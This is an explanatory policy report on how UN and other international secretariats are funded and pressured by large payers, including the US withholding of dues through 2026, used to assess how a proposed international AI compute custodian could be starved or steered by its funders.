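# How International Secretariats Are Funded, and What It Means for an AI Compute Custodian

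## How international secretariats are paid and how payers gain influence

An international secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization. Most secretariats pay their salaries and rent with money from the member states that govern the organization. If an international body held a key to the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems, who would fund it, and what could the funders make it do?

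An AI compute custodian would be an international organization whose approval a developer needs before running a very large AI computation. "Compute" means processing power, specifically the specialized chips in data centres on which companies train and run AI models. No custodian exists yet. Unlike most UN staff, its staff would have the power to refuse requests, and a refusal (or just a slow answer) could deprive a company of a product and a government of an advantage. The governments with the most to lose would probably be those of large, rich economies, which also pay the largest dues under the usual formulas.

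### Where the money comes from

Secretariats have five main kinds of income, which differ in who decides the amount, when the money arrives and what staff may spend it on.

| Source | Amount | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions: dues that members must pay | Members together, through a budget and a formula | A due date on paper, the payer in practice | Members together, through the budget |
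| Core contributions: gifts with no purpose attached | Donor | Donor | Governing body and secretariat |
| Earmarked contributions: gifts for a purpose, place or project that the donor names | Donor | Donor | Donor |
| Contributions in kind: staff, buildings, equipment | Donor | Donor | Mostly the donor, since a laboratory cannot pay a salary |
| Own income: fees, sales, rent, interest | Members set prices, users decide how much they buy | Users | Governing body and secretariat |

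Assessed contributions pay for the regular budget, the spending plan that members approve. Money from outside that budget is called extrabudgetary funding, and nearly all of it is voluntary and most of it earmarked. The labels vary a good deal between organizations. *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), a comparison by Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum for the UN system's inspection unit, omits definitions of financial terms because the system had last updated its common glossary in 2000.

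The regular budget is a small part of the UN system's income. It is $3.45 billion for 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) puts the income of the entire system, including its agencies and funds, at $68.3 billion in 2024. Donors have at least some say over how most voluntary contributions are used. *The Perfect UN Financing Storm* (Hendra, 2025) reports that core money, which donors do not earmark, made up just 12.7 per cent of voluntary contributions to the UN's development work in 2023.

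### How the UN divides the bill

The scale of assessments sets each member's percentage share of the assessed budget. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, adopts a new scale every three years based on a technical committee's calculations. The current scale, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), runs from 2025 to 2027.

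The calculation starts from gross national income, averaged over periods of three and six years and normally converted at market exchange rates. The committee then applies two discounts, one for countries with heavy external debt and one for countries whose income per head is below the average for all members. The low-income discount reduces a country's counted income by 80 per cent of the percentage by which its income per head falls below that average, so a country at half the average has 40 per cent of its income left out. China, with a huge economy but a modest income per head, has benefited from this discount in the past.

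Once the discounts are applied, each member's share is subject to limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, each of the least developed countries pays at most 0.01 per cent, and no member pays more than 22 per cent. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, a discount or ceiling that lowers one member's share raises the shares of others.

The United States pays 22 per cent of the budget, China 20.004, Japan 6.930 and Germany 5.692, so these four members cover more than half. For the 2026 budget, the American share is about $759 million before credits and adjustments, and the minimum share is $34,500. Of the 193 members, 136 each pay less than 0.1 per cent, and together they pay 2.3 per cent.

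Those 136 members make up more than two thirds of the Assembly. Budget questions put to a vote are decided by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site. The states that pay 2.3 per cent therefore have enough votes to set the budget for everyone else, but votes are rare and the Assembly takes most budget decisions by consensus. Consensus gives a large payer something close to a veto over the total, although the Charter gives it only one vote.

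The ceiling is meant to keep the organization from depending too heavily on one country, but members have also bargained over it. A briefing paper from Old Dominion University attributes the cut in the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent in 2000 to intense pressure from the US Congress. If that account is right, the United States, as the largest payer, partly shaped the formula that is supposed to limit its influence.

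### The duty to pay, and the penalty for not paying

Treaty law requires members to pay their assessed contributions. Article 17 of the UN Charter empowers the General Assembly to approve the budget, and its second paragraph obliges members to bear the organization's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly".

The main test of that duty came in the early 1960s, when France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in the Congo and the Middle East. The Assembly asked the UN's court, the International Court of Justice, whether the costs of those forces were "expenses of the Organization". The court's advisory opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), concluded by nine votes to five that they were.

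Opponents of the bill made two main arguments. The first was that Article 17 covers only the administrative budget, such as salaries and buildings. The Court replied that the drafters had used the word "administrative" two lines later, for the budgets of specialized agencies, and would have used it here too if they had meant it. It added that the Assembly's budgets had always included operational items such as technical assistance. The second argument was that peace and security belong to the Security Council, so the Assembly cannot bill members for them. The Court answered that the Charter gives the Council "primary" rather than exclusive responsibility, and that the Assembly has the power to apportion costs either way. In the Court's view, a cost is an expense of the organization if it serves one of the organization's purposes.

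The Court held that apportionment by the Assembly "creates the obligation" to pay, so a state that voted against an activity still owes its share. But the Court noted that a member need not pay more than the amount apportioned to it. If one state defaults, the others are not automatically liable for the gap. The Assembly could raise everyone's dues in a later budget, though members who had paid on time would have good reason to object.

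The Charter's only penalty for not paying is in Article 19. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its overdue contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly finds that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

Venezuela, which owed $38 million in January 2026, has lost its vote under Article 19. The United States then owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, almost sixty times as much, and could still vote. The rule measures debt against two years of a state's own dues, so a large payer can owe far more before it applies. For the United States, which pays 22 per cent of the budget, the threshold is 44 per cent of one year's budget.

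A member can also keep its vote without clearing its debt. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. It still owed the regular budget $1.312 billion, about 1.7 years of its dues at the 2026 level, yet a UN spokesman said that it was no longer in danger of losing its vote for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. A debtor just below the threshold has to pay roughly a year's dues every year to stay there. Article 19 therefore works as a very high cap on debt.

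A General Assembly vote also matters less to a great power than to most members. Article 19 does not apply to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its seat and veto. Assembly votes are also rarely close. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) found only a few that were decided by a single vote, including one on human cloning in 2003 and one on human rights in Iran in 2007.

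Still, the penalty seems to have some force. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, a 2025 post on his blog casquebleu, the analyst Eugene Chen estimated that Washington might need to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027 and thought the payment highly unlikely. Washington then paid $827 million within a week, shortly before the Assembly's annual debate. American officials had tied any payment to UN reforms, so the vote may not have been the main reason. But the timing suggests that even a weak sanction can set a minimum on what a large payer contributes.

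### Zero growth and the Geneva Group

Large payers that dislike the one-country, one-vote system can lawfully keep the budget small instead of withholding contributions. They usually do this through a growth rule. Zero real growth allows the budget to rise only with inflation. Zero nominal growth keeps the budget at the same amount, so inflation reduces its purchasing power every year. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, ten years of zero nominal growth reduce that purchasing power by about a quarter, without anyone having to propose a cut.

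The Geneva Group, an informal club of large contributors, promoted these rules across the UN system. The United States and the United Kingdom founded it in 1964, when many newly independent states were joining the UN, and full members must contribute more than one per cent of the regular budget. John Tilemann and John Carlson, two veterans of nuclear diplomacy, wrote in The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* that the group began imposing zero real growth in the 1980s and later moved to zero nominal growth. Records from the time fit the first part of that account. In July 1986 a British minister told Parliament that his government favoured zero real growth for UN agencies financed by assessed contributions (Hansard, 1986). In March 1991 a committee of UN agencies was still planning around the same demand from governments, according to the UN System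 Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Jointly financed activities*.

The large payers have a reasonable case. Brett Schaefer, a former member of the UN committee that prepares the scale, told GZERO Media that many countries voting on the budget have little "financial skin in the game". A state that pays 0.001 per cent bears almost none of the cost of a new programme but may get much of the benefit.

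Tilemann and Carlson object that the rules applied to every agency regardless of its work, so money for nuclear inspections shrank while the number of inspections grew. They add that governments that had insisted on a frozen budget then offered extrabudgetary money for the programmes they considered vital. Total funding might recover, but donors now chose the programmes instead of the members as a whole.

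### Starving, steering and anticipation

Payers can starve a secretariat, weakening it by cutting or delaying its money. They can also steer it, changing what it does through conditions on the money or through its fear of losing the money.

Steering a secretariat and starving it can happen separately. A payer can use an earmarked gift to steer a secretariat while leaving it richer. A payer in a domestic budget crisis may starve a secretariat without wanting anything from it. A payer that withholds money and issues a list of demands does both. The United States did roughly this in April 2026, when it told the UN that it would not release the billions it owed unless the organization cut costs and made changes to counter Chinese influence.

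States can also steer a secretariat's work through budget negotiations. Raphaël Viana David, who researches UN funding at the International Service for Human Rights, found cases of China and Russia blocking or cutting funds for UN investigations into human rights abuses. A state can do this and still pay its own dues in full. For a custodian, the equivalent would be a budget that funds technical research generously but leaves very little for inspectors.

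Large payers can steer a secretariat without acting, because senior staff anticipate what would annoy them and adjust before anyone withholds money. Suppose a custodian's staff think that refusing a permit to a company from the largest paying state carries a one in ten chance of losing that state's contribution, which is 22 per cent of the budget. The expected loss is 2.2 per cent of the budget. For a company from a state that pays 0.1 per cent, the same chance gives an expected loss of 0.01 per cent. Staff therefore have a reason to review the first company's application more leniently, even if nobody has made a threat.

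Clean evidence of this is hard to find, because when a secretariat successfully anticipates a payer's wishes, there is no missed payment or written demand. The UN's recent budget is an example. In 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cuts of up to 20 per cent, and the Assembly approved a 2026 budget 7.6 per cent below the previous one. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, claimed credit for his country. Viana David described the American aim as "a trimmed-down UN that is more palatable to the US". The secretariat may have been trying to please its largest payer, but it was also running out of cash and would probably have had to shrink anyway. Budget figures alone cannot show how much each reason mattered.

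### How long the cash lasts

A threat to withhold contributions is more frightening to a secretariat when its runway is short. Runway is how long the secretariat can keep spending at its approved rate after a payer stops paying. Its reserve, which UN bodies call a working capital fund, covers spending until contributions arrive. Suppose the budget is 100, the reserve is 8, and the largest payer, whose share is 22, sends nothing all year, while the secretariat neither borrows nor cuts spending.

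If all the other members pay in January, the secretariat starts the year with 78 from them and 8 in reserve. It spends 100 a year, so the cash lasts 86/100 of a year, or about 10.3 months. If the others pay evenly through the year, the secretariat spends 22 a year more than it receives, and the reserve runs out after 8/22 of a year, or about 4.4 months.

In general, let *s* be the missing share of the budget and *r* the reserve, both as fractions of one year's budget, with *r* smaller than *s*. The runway in years is:

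- 1 − *s* + *r*, if the others pay in January
- *r* / *s*, if the others pay evenly

Real payments fall in between. If a fraction *p* of the other members' money arrives in January and the rest comes in evenly, the runway is [*r* + *p*(1 − *s*)] / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]. If half arrives in January, the runway in the example is about 9.2 months.

| Who stops paying | Reserve | Others pay in January | Others pay evenly |
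|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer (22) | 8 | 10.3 months | 4.4 months |
| Two largest payers (42) | 8 | 7.9 months | 2.3 months |
| Largest payer (22) | 0 | 9.4 months | none |

The secretariat has 86 to spend over the year in both versions of the first row. With January payments, it runs at full speed until the money is gone and then has nothing until the new year. It hits the limit early if payments are spread evenly, but can carry on at 78 per cent.

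These numbers are close to the UN's own. In the United Nations assessment document for 2025, a member with a share of 0.010 per cent advances $25,000 to the working capital fund, which implies a fund of about $250 million, or 7 per cent of the 2026 budget. Members should pay within 30 days of receiving a letter sent in January, but only a minority do, according to the human rights organization ISHR. The UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves, the Hindustan Times (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) attributes the shortage partly to a rule that made the UN credit unspent money back to members even when it had never received that money, and reports that the Assembly suspended the rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial.

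A payer can put pressure on an organization just by paying later in the year. Between 1981 and 1983 the United States moved its dues for the UN and eleven other organizations from quarterly instalments to a single payment in the last quarter, partly to save money on its own budget and partly to press the organizations to restrain theirs. It still intended to pay in full within the year. The American assessment for the UN in 1983 was $175.5 million, so by the end of September the UN would have received about $132 million less than under quarterly payments. That shortfall was larger than the UN's working capital fund, which the UN had just raised from $40 million to $100 million.

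Congress's auditors examined the policy in GAO's *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983). Late payment had contributed to cash shortages that emptied reserves at some organizations, and the International Labour Organization had borrowed from commercial lenders. But the auditors could not identify any effect on the organizations' programmes, and they doubted that the delay would do much to limit budget growth. Other members of the Geneva Group also wanted small budgets, but they were unhappy with the policy because they regarded late payment as a breach of legal obligations. The delay therefore strained the secretariats while giving a large payer little visible influence over them. The audit covered the first two years of a policy under which the full dues still arrived, so it is weaker evidence about a payer who might not pay at all.

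If that payer stopped paying, the secretariat would run out of money long before Article 19 took away the payer's vote. A member with no arrears that stops paying in January loses its vote two years later at the earliest. In the example, the secretariat's money runs out within the first eleven months, and in the worse case before the middle of May. To keep spending at its approved rate until the penalty applies, the secretariat would need a reserve of 44, more than five times what it has.

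## The United Nations regular budget, from the Kassebaum amendment to the cash crisis of 2026

The United States pays the UN more than any other country, and also owes it the most. Part of the debt comes from a slow budget calendar, but since the 1980s Congress and several presidents have deliberately withheld money to make the UN change how it votes, what it spends or how it divides the bill. They have won substantial concessions this way, though usually not the ones they first asked for.

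### The Kassebaum amendment of 1985

In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas and Representative Gerald Solomon of New York, both Republicans. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* quotes its wording. From fiscal year 1987 the United States could pay no more than 20 per cent of the annual budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies, unless the organization weighted members' votes on budget matters by what they paid. The American share was then 25 per cent, so the cap held back a fifth of the country's dues.

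Western governments had tried and failed in the first half of the 1980s to hold the UN budget to zero growth. According to the Heritage Foundation, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, testified that the states paying more than 85 per cent of the budget regularly voted against it and lost to states paying less than 10 per cent. The United States had already proposed weighted voting on the budget just before the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, where the great powers drafted an outline of the new organization, according to Heritage's *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments*.

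The UN could hardly deliver the weighted voting Congress was asking for. Article 18 of the Charter gives each member one vote, and a Charter amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Most of the states whose ratification was needed would have lost influence under weighted voting. An August 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial, *U.S. Hands on the U.N. Throat*, saw some merit in a new budget system but objected to Congress ordering one by itself.

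Other members of Congress preferred smaller deductions. Heritage's *U.S. Leverage at the U.N* describes two from the same year. Don Sundquist of Tennessee got Congress to withhold about $18 million a year, the American share of the salaries of Soviet staff who handed much of their pay to Moscow. Pat Swindall of Georgia proposed withholding another $20 million, the American share of the budget of the UN's information department. Such deductions have little effect on the spending they target, because all dues go into one fund. If the United States withheld its share of the information department's budget, the UN would have $20 million less overall, and the members together would still decide whether to cut that department.

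In December 1986 the General Assembly responded to the pressure by adopting a new budget procedure in resolution 41/213. The resolution built on the report of the Group of 18, government experts appointed by the Assembly, who earlier that year had recommended staff cuts and looked for a way of budgeting that large payers could accept. Under the new procedure, the Secretary-General gave members an outline of the total well before the detailed budget. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, a smaller body of member states, reviewed the outline and worked by consensus. The Fifth Committee, where all members discuss money, then sought the broadest possible agreement before anything went to the Assembly. The resolution did not change the Charter's voting rules, so members could still force a vote.

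The consensus practice gave Washington an effective veto over the budget total. By April 1987 Kassebaum had agreed to modify her amendment because the UN had accepted reforms that gave the largest payers "a greater voice in budget matters", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations*. Washington did not get weighted voting, and a bill before the U.S. Congress in 2005 still had a section on it. The veto was also not exclusive to Washington, since any member can hold up a consensus, as China and Russia have done over human rights investigations.

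The amendment probably deserves much of the credit for the new procedure. The Assembly acted within about a year, and the UN came close to bankruptcy in the two years before October 1988 largely because of the withheld dues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress No Longer Hostile, Kassebaum Tells U.N. Leader*. But withholding dues did not win the United States general goodwill. Average support for American positions among other members fell from 25.5 per cent to a record low of 18.6 per cent by 1987, according to Heritage's figures.

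### The peacekeeping cap and the Helms-Biden law

The UN bills peacekeeping separately, on a scale that charges the permanent members of the Security Council more than their usual shares. In 1994 Congress capped the American contribution at 25 per cent of the total. It often waived the cap until 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). When Congress does not waive it, the amount billed above the cap automatically becomes a debt to the UN.

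The yearly difference is now small. The UN assesses the United States at 26.15 per cent, which is 1.15 points above the cap, or about $62 million of the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion. The gap has been larger in the past, and the unpaid amounts add up. Human Rights Watch puts the arrears from the cap alone at more than $1 billion before the United States stopped paying in 2025.

By the late 1990s the total American debt was large enough to bargain over. The UN counted $1.293 billion at the end of 1998, while the State Department counted about $712 million, according to Heritage's *Congress Should Hold the Line on U.N. Reform*. (Heritage gives the difference as $472 million, but its totals differ by $581 million.) The State Department left out money that Congress had ordered it to withhold. Under the US Constitution a statute ranks equally with a treaty, and courts apply whichever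 is later. The US government therefore did not consider a payment overdue if American law forbade it.

Under the Helms-Biden law of 1999, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden, the United States offered to pay its arrears in instalments as the UN met a list of conditions. The main financial condition was a smaller American share of the budget. Congress also barred the State Department from paying more than 22 per cent of the regular budget, a limit that became part of the U.S. Code. In 2000, UN members lowered the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent to match. At the level of the 2026 budget, this reduction shifts about $104 million a year to other members.

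In effect, the UN gave the United States a permanent discount in exchange for money the United States already owed. The other members did not have a much better option, because if they had kept the American share at 25 per cent, Congress would have paid 22 and the rest would have gone into arrears. They could also grant the reduction through an ordinary decision on the scale of assessments, without amending the Charter. But the episode set an awkward precedent, because it showed that arrears can give large payers leverage in a later negotiation. If a custodian let its members settle old debts in exchange for new terms, its largest payer would have a reason to run up debts.

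### How Washington stopped paying in 2025

The State Department pays dues to international organizations from a single account, which held about $1.58 billion for fiscal year 2025. In July 2025 Congress took back $201.8 million of it. On 28 August President Trump proposed cancelling another $521 million. A president can legally withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a proposal, but the fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the money would expire before Congress had to vote. This is known as a pocket rescission. In *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected the UN to get less than half of what the United States had promised unless Congress acted.

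That left $854 million for the year. In its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), the State Department told Congress on 11 September how it would use what remained. The table shows selected amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Organization | Still owed | Planned payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 269.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Organization of American States | 35.2 | 17.6 | 50% |
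| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | 117.6 | 78.2 | 66% |
| NATO | 81.9 | 81.9 | 100% |
| IAEA | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% |
| World Trade Organization | 28.5 | 28.5 | 100% |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 20.7 | 20.7 | 100% |

A shortage of money explains only part of this. The department planned to carry $95.7 million into the next fiscal year, enough to cover more than a third of the remaining UN bill. Dues to the UN and to the smaller technical bodies were all legal obligations, but the department chose to pay most of the smaller bodies in full and the UN nothing more. The letter gives no reasons for this ranking.

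According to the same letter, the department had already paid the UN $327 million in fiscal year 2025. Yet UN officials say the United States paid nothing into the regular budget in 2025, according to a Reuters report on bbc.bm (2026). Both statements can be true, because fiscal year 2025 began in the United States on 1 October 2024 and the $327 million presumably arrived before the end of that December.

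The UN ran through its reserves quickly. At the end of September 2025, members owed the regular budget $1.87 billion, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion. By then the UN had borrowed its entire working capital fund, and its management chief, Catherine Pollard, expected to borrow from a second reserve in October. After that, only surplus cash from closed war crimes tribunals would remain. Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025) reports that Guterres told members the UN was in a "race to bankruptcy" and again raised a proposal to stop returning unspent money to them when cash was short. Members had already put off a decision on this proposal once.

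On 1 December, $1.586 billion was still unpaid, according to UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). The UN ended the year with 76.7 per cent of its assessments collected and $1.57 billion unpaid.

### From withdrawal to a partial payment

On 7 January 2026 Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) names UN Women and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, among them. Leaving a UN body does not necessarily lower a member's dues. UNCTAD, for example, draws on the regular budget, to which the United States still owes its full percentage. The World Health Organization, which the United States also left that month, has its own membership and dues.

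Later in January Guterres warned members that the UN faced financial collapse and could run out of cash by July. In February Ambassador Mike Waltz promised a significant down payment within weeks. The United States then paid about $160 million, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. That was roughly 7 per cent of its debt to the regular budget.

The conditions Washington set in April for further payments included limits on China's contributions to certain UN-managed funds, according to *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The United States was therefore using the dues it owed to restrict a rival's voluntary contributions. A UN spokesman replied that dues are treaty obligations that no member can make conditional.

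UN officials kept changing their estimate of when the cash would run out. By May they expected mid-August, and in early July the end of August. The UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said he would get through the annual meeting of world leaders in September "by scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it would pay $725 million, and the money reached the UN on 15 September.

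China also had a large part in this. In early July 2026, months after the due date, it still owed about $430 million, or 12 per cent of the year's budget. In 2025 it did not pay until 29 October. In 2026 the UN's website recorded a Chinese payment of $641.4 million on 1 September, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN*. This exceeds the July debt, so it probably includes instalments from earlier in the year.

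China pays its regular dues late but within the year, so its lateness does much less harm than American non-payment. It mattered in 2026 because the American money was missing too. With the reserves gone, a delay by China alone could decide whether the secretariat could pay its staff in September. Chinese diplomats do not seem to have demanded anything in return for the money, and they criticized the United States for its arrears. But any threat from China would have been more credible than in a year when the largest payer had paid.

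### Returning money that never arrived

In June 2026 members fixed one cause of the shortage, the rule that credited unspent money back to them. For about 75 years the rule had applied even when money was unspent only because members had not paid.

Suppose the budget stays at 100, the largest payer owes 22 and pays nothing, and everyone else pays in full. The UN collects 78 and spends 78. The other 22 counts as unspent, so the UN credits 22 to all members in proportion to their shares. The members that paid get 17.16 off their next bill, and the member that paid nothing gets 4.84 off its own.

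The following year the paying members owe 78 − 17.16 = 60.84, and that is all the UN can spend. The 39.16 left unspent produces larger credits. If a share *s* of the budget stays unpaid, spending in year *n* falls to (1 − *s*)ⁿ of the approved budget. With *s* at 22 per cent, spending is 78, then 60.8, then 47.5. In practice the credits arrive after a delay, which slows the decline, but the shortage still grows if one member keeps refusing to pay.

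On 30 June, the Fifth Committee agreed by consensus to try a new method for four years. The UN will still return unspent money, but only the part it holds in cash. In the example, it would return nothing, and spending would stay at 78. The UN had expected to return $1.5 billion in less than 12 months and now expects to return about $320 million, according to its *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

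Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) gives Ramanathan's breakdown of the larger sum. The UN would have returned $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027. He compared the rule change to keeping a damaged boat afloat until it reaches the coast.

Governments kept this rule for decades and agreed to change it only when the organization was two months from running out of cash. A Japanese delegate said the deal took "several nights in the basement". A new body could avoid the problem by writing the cash test into its financial rules at the start, before any member has credits to lose.

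### What the UN cut

The 2026 budget abolished about 2,900 posts, and by October Guterres put the reduction at 3,116. According to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*, he told members that staff had been affected less than they might have been because planning began a year and a half before the expected shortfalls. This is fairly direct evidence that the secretariat was shrinking because it expected a shortfall.

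A State Department official claimed American credit for "historic reforms" and nearly $1 billion in cuts, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. The United States got the smaller UN it wanted, but the cuts did not solve the cash problem. The 2026 budget was $270 million below the 2025 level, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, which is much less than a full year of American dues, about $767 million. A budget cut also lowers every member's dues, including those of members who would have paid. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that a smaller budget cannot solve a payment problem.

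Peacekeeping lost more. In October 2025 Guterres told missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service. Missions gave up field positions and closed sites where they had protected civilians, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke*. The Security Council, which had authorized these missions, had made no political decision to shrink them.

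In the Security Council, the United States can veto a new mission or its renewal, but it needs other members' votes to change a mandate. By not paying, it could help shrink missions while their mandates stayed the same. A custodian could likewise keep its inspection powers but lose the money its inspectors need to travel.

### How much the United States owes

News reports in 2026 put the American debt to the United Nations at anywhere from nearly $4 billion to more than $5 billion. The figures differ mostly because they refer to different dates and cover different budgets.

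The figures for the regular budget agree closely. The United States owed $2.19 billion at the start of February, then paid about $160 million that month and $725 million in September. That leaves $1.305 billion, and a UN spokesman put the debt at $1.312 billion in September.

The spokesman also put the peacekeeping debt at $2.38 billion for current missions and $528 million for closed ones, as Karymova (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Vesti. The Congressional Research Service's figure for 30 September is about $40 million higher, at $2.95 billion, which brings its total to $4.26 billion. The difference is roughly what the United States owed the UN's tribunals in February, so the Service may have counted that debt with peacekeeping.

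Adding the September payments back gives about $5.09 billion, which is consistent with the figure of more than $5 billion in L'Orient Today's late-August article *Guterres says he expects budget contribution from US very soon*.

The United States disputes the total, and its own count is probably lower for two reasons. First, the deferred payment schedule adopted in the Reagan years still delays some of the money by up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States normally pays the UN's January bill from the budget year that starts the following October. At the end of September, about $767 million of the $1.31 billion regular budget debt was therefore only about to come due on the American schedule. The remaining half a billion dollars or so was late on either schedule. Second, the State Department has not traditionally counted money that American law requires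 it to withhold, such as the amount above the peacekeeping cap.

By October, unpaid regular budget dues had fallen to $1.46 billion, from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and 141 members had paid in full, according to the Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). An Indian diplomat told the Fifth Committee that one state owed over 90 per cent of the regular budget arrears. Unpaid peacekeeping dues had risen to $4.1 billion, and two states owed about 88 per cent of them. If the United States owed $2.95 billion of this, the other state, probably China, owed about $660 million.

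In mid-November, *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, still put the American debt at about $4 billion. The next bill arrives in January 2027. If members approve Guterres's proposed 2027 budget, the American share will be about $750 million before credits, and the regular budget debt will be back above $2 billion unless Washington pays more first.

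### Whether withholding is justified

Supporters of withholding argue that a large payer has no other effective way to control spending. Ordinary diplomacy failed in the early 1980s, and withholding then produced a new budget procedure within about two years. On this view, a brief breach of the rules improved the organization.

They also have a precedent. After France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s, the Assembly did not take away their votes. In 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to do the same.

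The usual reply is that dues are a treaty obligation. American law may forbid a payment, but a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion leaves a state some room to dispute whether a particular cost serves the UN's purposes. It gives no support to a state that accepts the costs as valid but wants something in return for paying them, as with the Kassebaum amendment and the 2026 conditions. Some of the smaller deductions, such as the one for Soviet salaries, were at least objections to a specific use of the money.

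I think the argument that a majority of small payers imposes budgets on large ones was also much weaker in 2026 than in 1985. Kirkpatrick complained about budgets that large payers had voted against. Since resolution 41/213, the United States has had an effective veto over the total, and Waltz claimed credit for the 2026 budget.

UN members are bound by treaty to pay their dues, but that obligation does little to produce the money. The UN can send a bill and remind a member of what it owes, but only the member's legislature can provide the funds, and its executive may decide not to spend them. A custodian's founding treaty would have the same weakness if it relied on ordinary dues.

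A US plan to pay an organisation in full one year does not guarantee full payment the next. The OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons sites and is one of the closest existing analogues to a custodian, was among the bodies that the State Department planned in September 2025 to pay in full. By October 2026 the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for that year, according to an expert quoted in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. In November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget and had used up an €8 million reserve.

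With a quarter of the budget missing and a reserve of about a tenth of the budget, the formula for early payers gives a runway of roughly ten months. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in late November that the organisation would pause operational activities in December and revise its plans for 2027. Those plans include deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons that still needed to be destroyed.

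## UNESCO and the repeated loss of its largest payer

The UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) is a UN agency with its own members, budget and dues. It is based in Paris, where it keeps the World Heritage list, compiles education statistics and helps coordinate tsunami warnings. The United States has three times given notice that it would leave, in 1983, 2017 and 2025, and between 2011 and 2018 it stayed a member but paid nothing. While the UN in New York has mostly had to wait for American money, UNESCO has gone without it for about thirty of the years since 1984.

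### The exit of 1984

In December 1983 the US Secretary of State told UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, that the United States would leave the organization a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014), the US government thought M'Bow managed UNESCO badly and objected that it would not hold its budget to zero growth. The US government also disliked resolutions against Israel and a shift in UNESCO's language from the rights of individuals to the rights of peoples.

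The best-known complaint was about the press. UNESCO had become the main forum for a proposed New World Information and Communication Order, which developing countries hoped would reduce the dominance of a few Western news agencies. Western governments and publishers feared it would give governments an excuse to license and control journalists. Britain left a year after the United States and came back in 1997.

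UNESCO's scale of assessments closely follows the UN's, so it lost about a quarter of its assessed income when the United States left, and a much smaller share when Britain did. It had to shrink, but some experts later told American policymakers that it had carried out its mission and many of its activities without American money.

UNESCO changed the policies that Washington had complained about. M'Bow left in 1987, and under his successor, Federico Mayor of Spain, UNESCO gave up the new information order and went back to promoting a free press. Koïchiro Matsuura of Japan, who took over in 1999, cut senior posts. In September 2002 President George W. Bush announced that UNESCO had reformed and that the United States would return, which it did in October 2003.

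This is probably the best evidence that leaving an organization can change it, but the timing complicates that reading. UNESCO had dropped the information order by about 1990, yet the United States stayed away for more than another decade. The end of the Cold War had also removed Soviet support for the order. Bush announced the return in the speech in which he asked the UN to act against Iraq, when he had his own reasons to make a gesture to the UN.

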